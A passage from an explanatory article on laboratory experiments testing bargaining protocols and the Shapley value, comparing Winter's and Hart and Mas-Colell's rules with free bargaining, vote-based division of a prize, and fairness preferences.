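On average, the first speakers in Winter's protocol asked for slightly less than their Shapley value. The match therefore supports the Shapley value as a description of the outcomes people reach, but not the strategic reasoning that is supposed to produce them.

Other changes to the rules also had smaller or different effects than theory predicts. *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compares three versions of Winter's protocol, with one period or with two periods and different costs of delay, and reports similar outcomes despite different predictions. The same team tested Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein's bidding protocol, which performed worse than Hart and Mas-Colell's despite its stronger theoretical guarantee. The researchers suspect that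 participants found its rules too complicated.

### Bargaining with fewer rules

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental Nash program*, then had 344 other students play the same four games with hardly any protocol. For five to six minutes, anyone could make, withdraw or revise a proposal at any time. Some groups made offers and others made demands, and half the groups of each type could also chat. Their counts of the coalitions that formed give the following rates of full cooperation, which again leave out the player who adds nothing in game 2.

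| Rules | Groups that fully cooperated |
|---|---|
| Winter's protocol | 40% |
| Hart and Mas-Colell's protocol | 62% |
| Free demands, without chat | 70% |
| Free demands, with chat | 76% |
| Free offers, without chat | 69% |
| Free offers, with chat | 79% |

The large gap between demands and offers disappeared. For offers, the improvement over Hart and Mas-Colell's protocol was statistically clear in only two of the four games, so the case against Winter's rules is stronger. Chat also made equal splits more common.

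Free bargaining did better because people could revise their proposals. First offers were less likely to succeed than under Hart and Mas-Colell's rules, but negotiators then moved towards divisions that others would accept. In one group, player 4 first offered (25, 25, 23, 27). Player 3 countered with (20, 25, 25, 30), close to the Shapley value, but after two more proposals the group settled on 25 each. Hart and Mas-Colell's rules would have excluded player 4 after the first refusal. Their theorem relies on permanently excluding a refused proposer, but this rule harms the group when people make offers that others refuse.

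Still, revision has risks. When players could make offers freely but could not chat, 13% of negotiations ended without a coalition. Free bargaining also requires everyone to be available at once, which isn't always possible.

### Dividing a prize by vote

In three-player majority voting, the predicted split depends on the bargaining rules. Under Baron and Ferejohn's rules, a patient proposer keeps about 2/3 of the prize. If the players instead make demands in turn, the first can't get more than 1/2, because the second would undercut them and team up with the third. The first player and their partner therefore each get 1/2.

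Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Massimo Morelli compared offers and demands in such voting games in 2005. According to Chessa and colleagues' summary, the first mover had some advantage under both sets of rules, but the difference between them was much smaller than predicted. The theory overestimated the effect of the rules here, while in the Shapley experiments it predicted the same result for two protocols that performed very differently. Assuming that rules matter less, or more, than the theory predicts would not correct both errors.

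### Money is not utility

A theorem about a protocol assumes that the payoffs are the players' true utilities, that everybody knows them, and that everybody plays an equilibrium. Experimenters control only the money, so if people refuse an unequal offer, the reason may be that the money payoffs don't match their true utilities.

In the workshop, when a refused proposer always leaves, the workers let the owner keep all 60 only because they would also get nothing by refusing. If they resented the offer even slightly, they would refuse it, and an owner who expected this would have to offer them more. The players would still be in equilibrium, but in a different game, and the Shapley value calculated from the money would no longer correctly predict the outcome.

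De Clippel and Rozen (2019) offer some support for this explanation in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*. They asked impartial observers to divide money among people whose contributions varied, and a mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well. The observers weren't bargaining, so neither fear of refusal nor hope of future votes can explain their preference for equality.

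But fairness alone doesn't explain why the students who left Winter's protocol early often gave up money that the whole group could have shared, or why students playing the same games cooperated much more often when they could revise their proposals. People also don't always know each other's payoffs. J. Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth found in 1982 that the information bargainers shared about their payoffs affected the agreement, although the Nash bargaining solution still predicted well in many cases. To predict real agreements from a protocol, a theorist therefore has to find out what the players care about and what they know, as well as who moves when.
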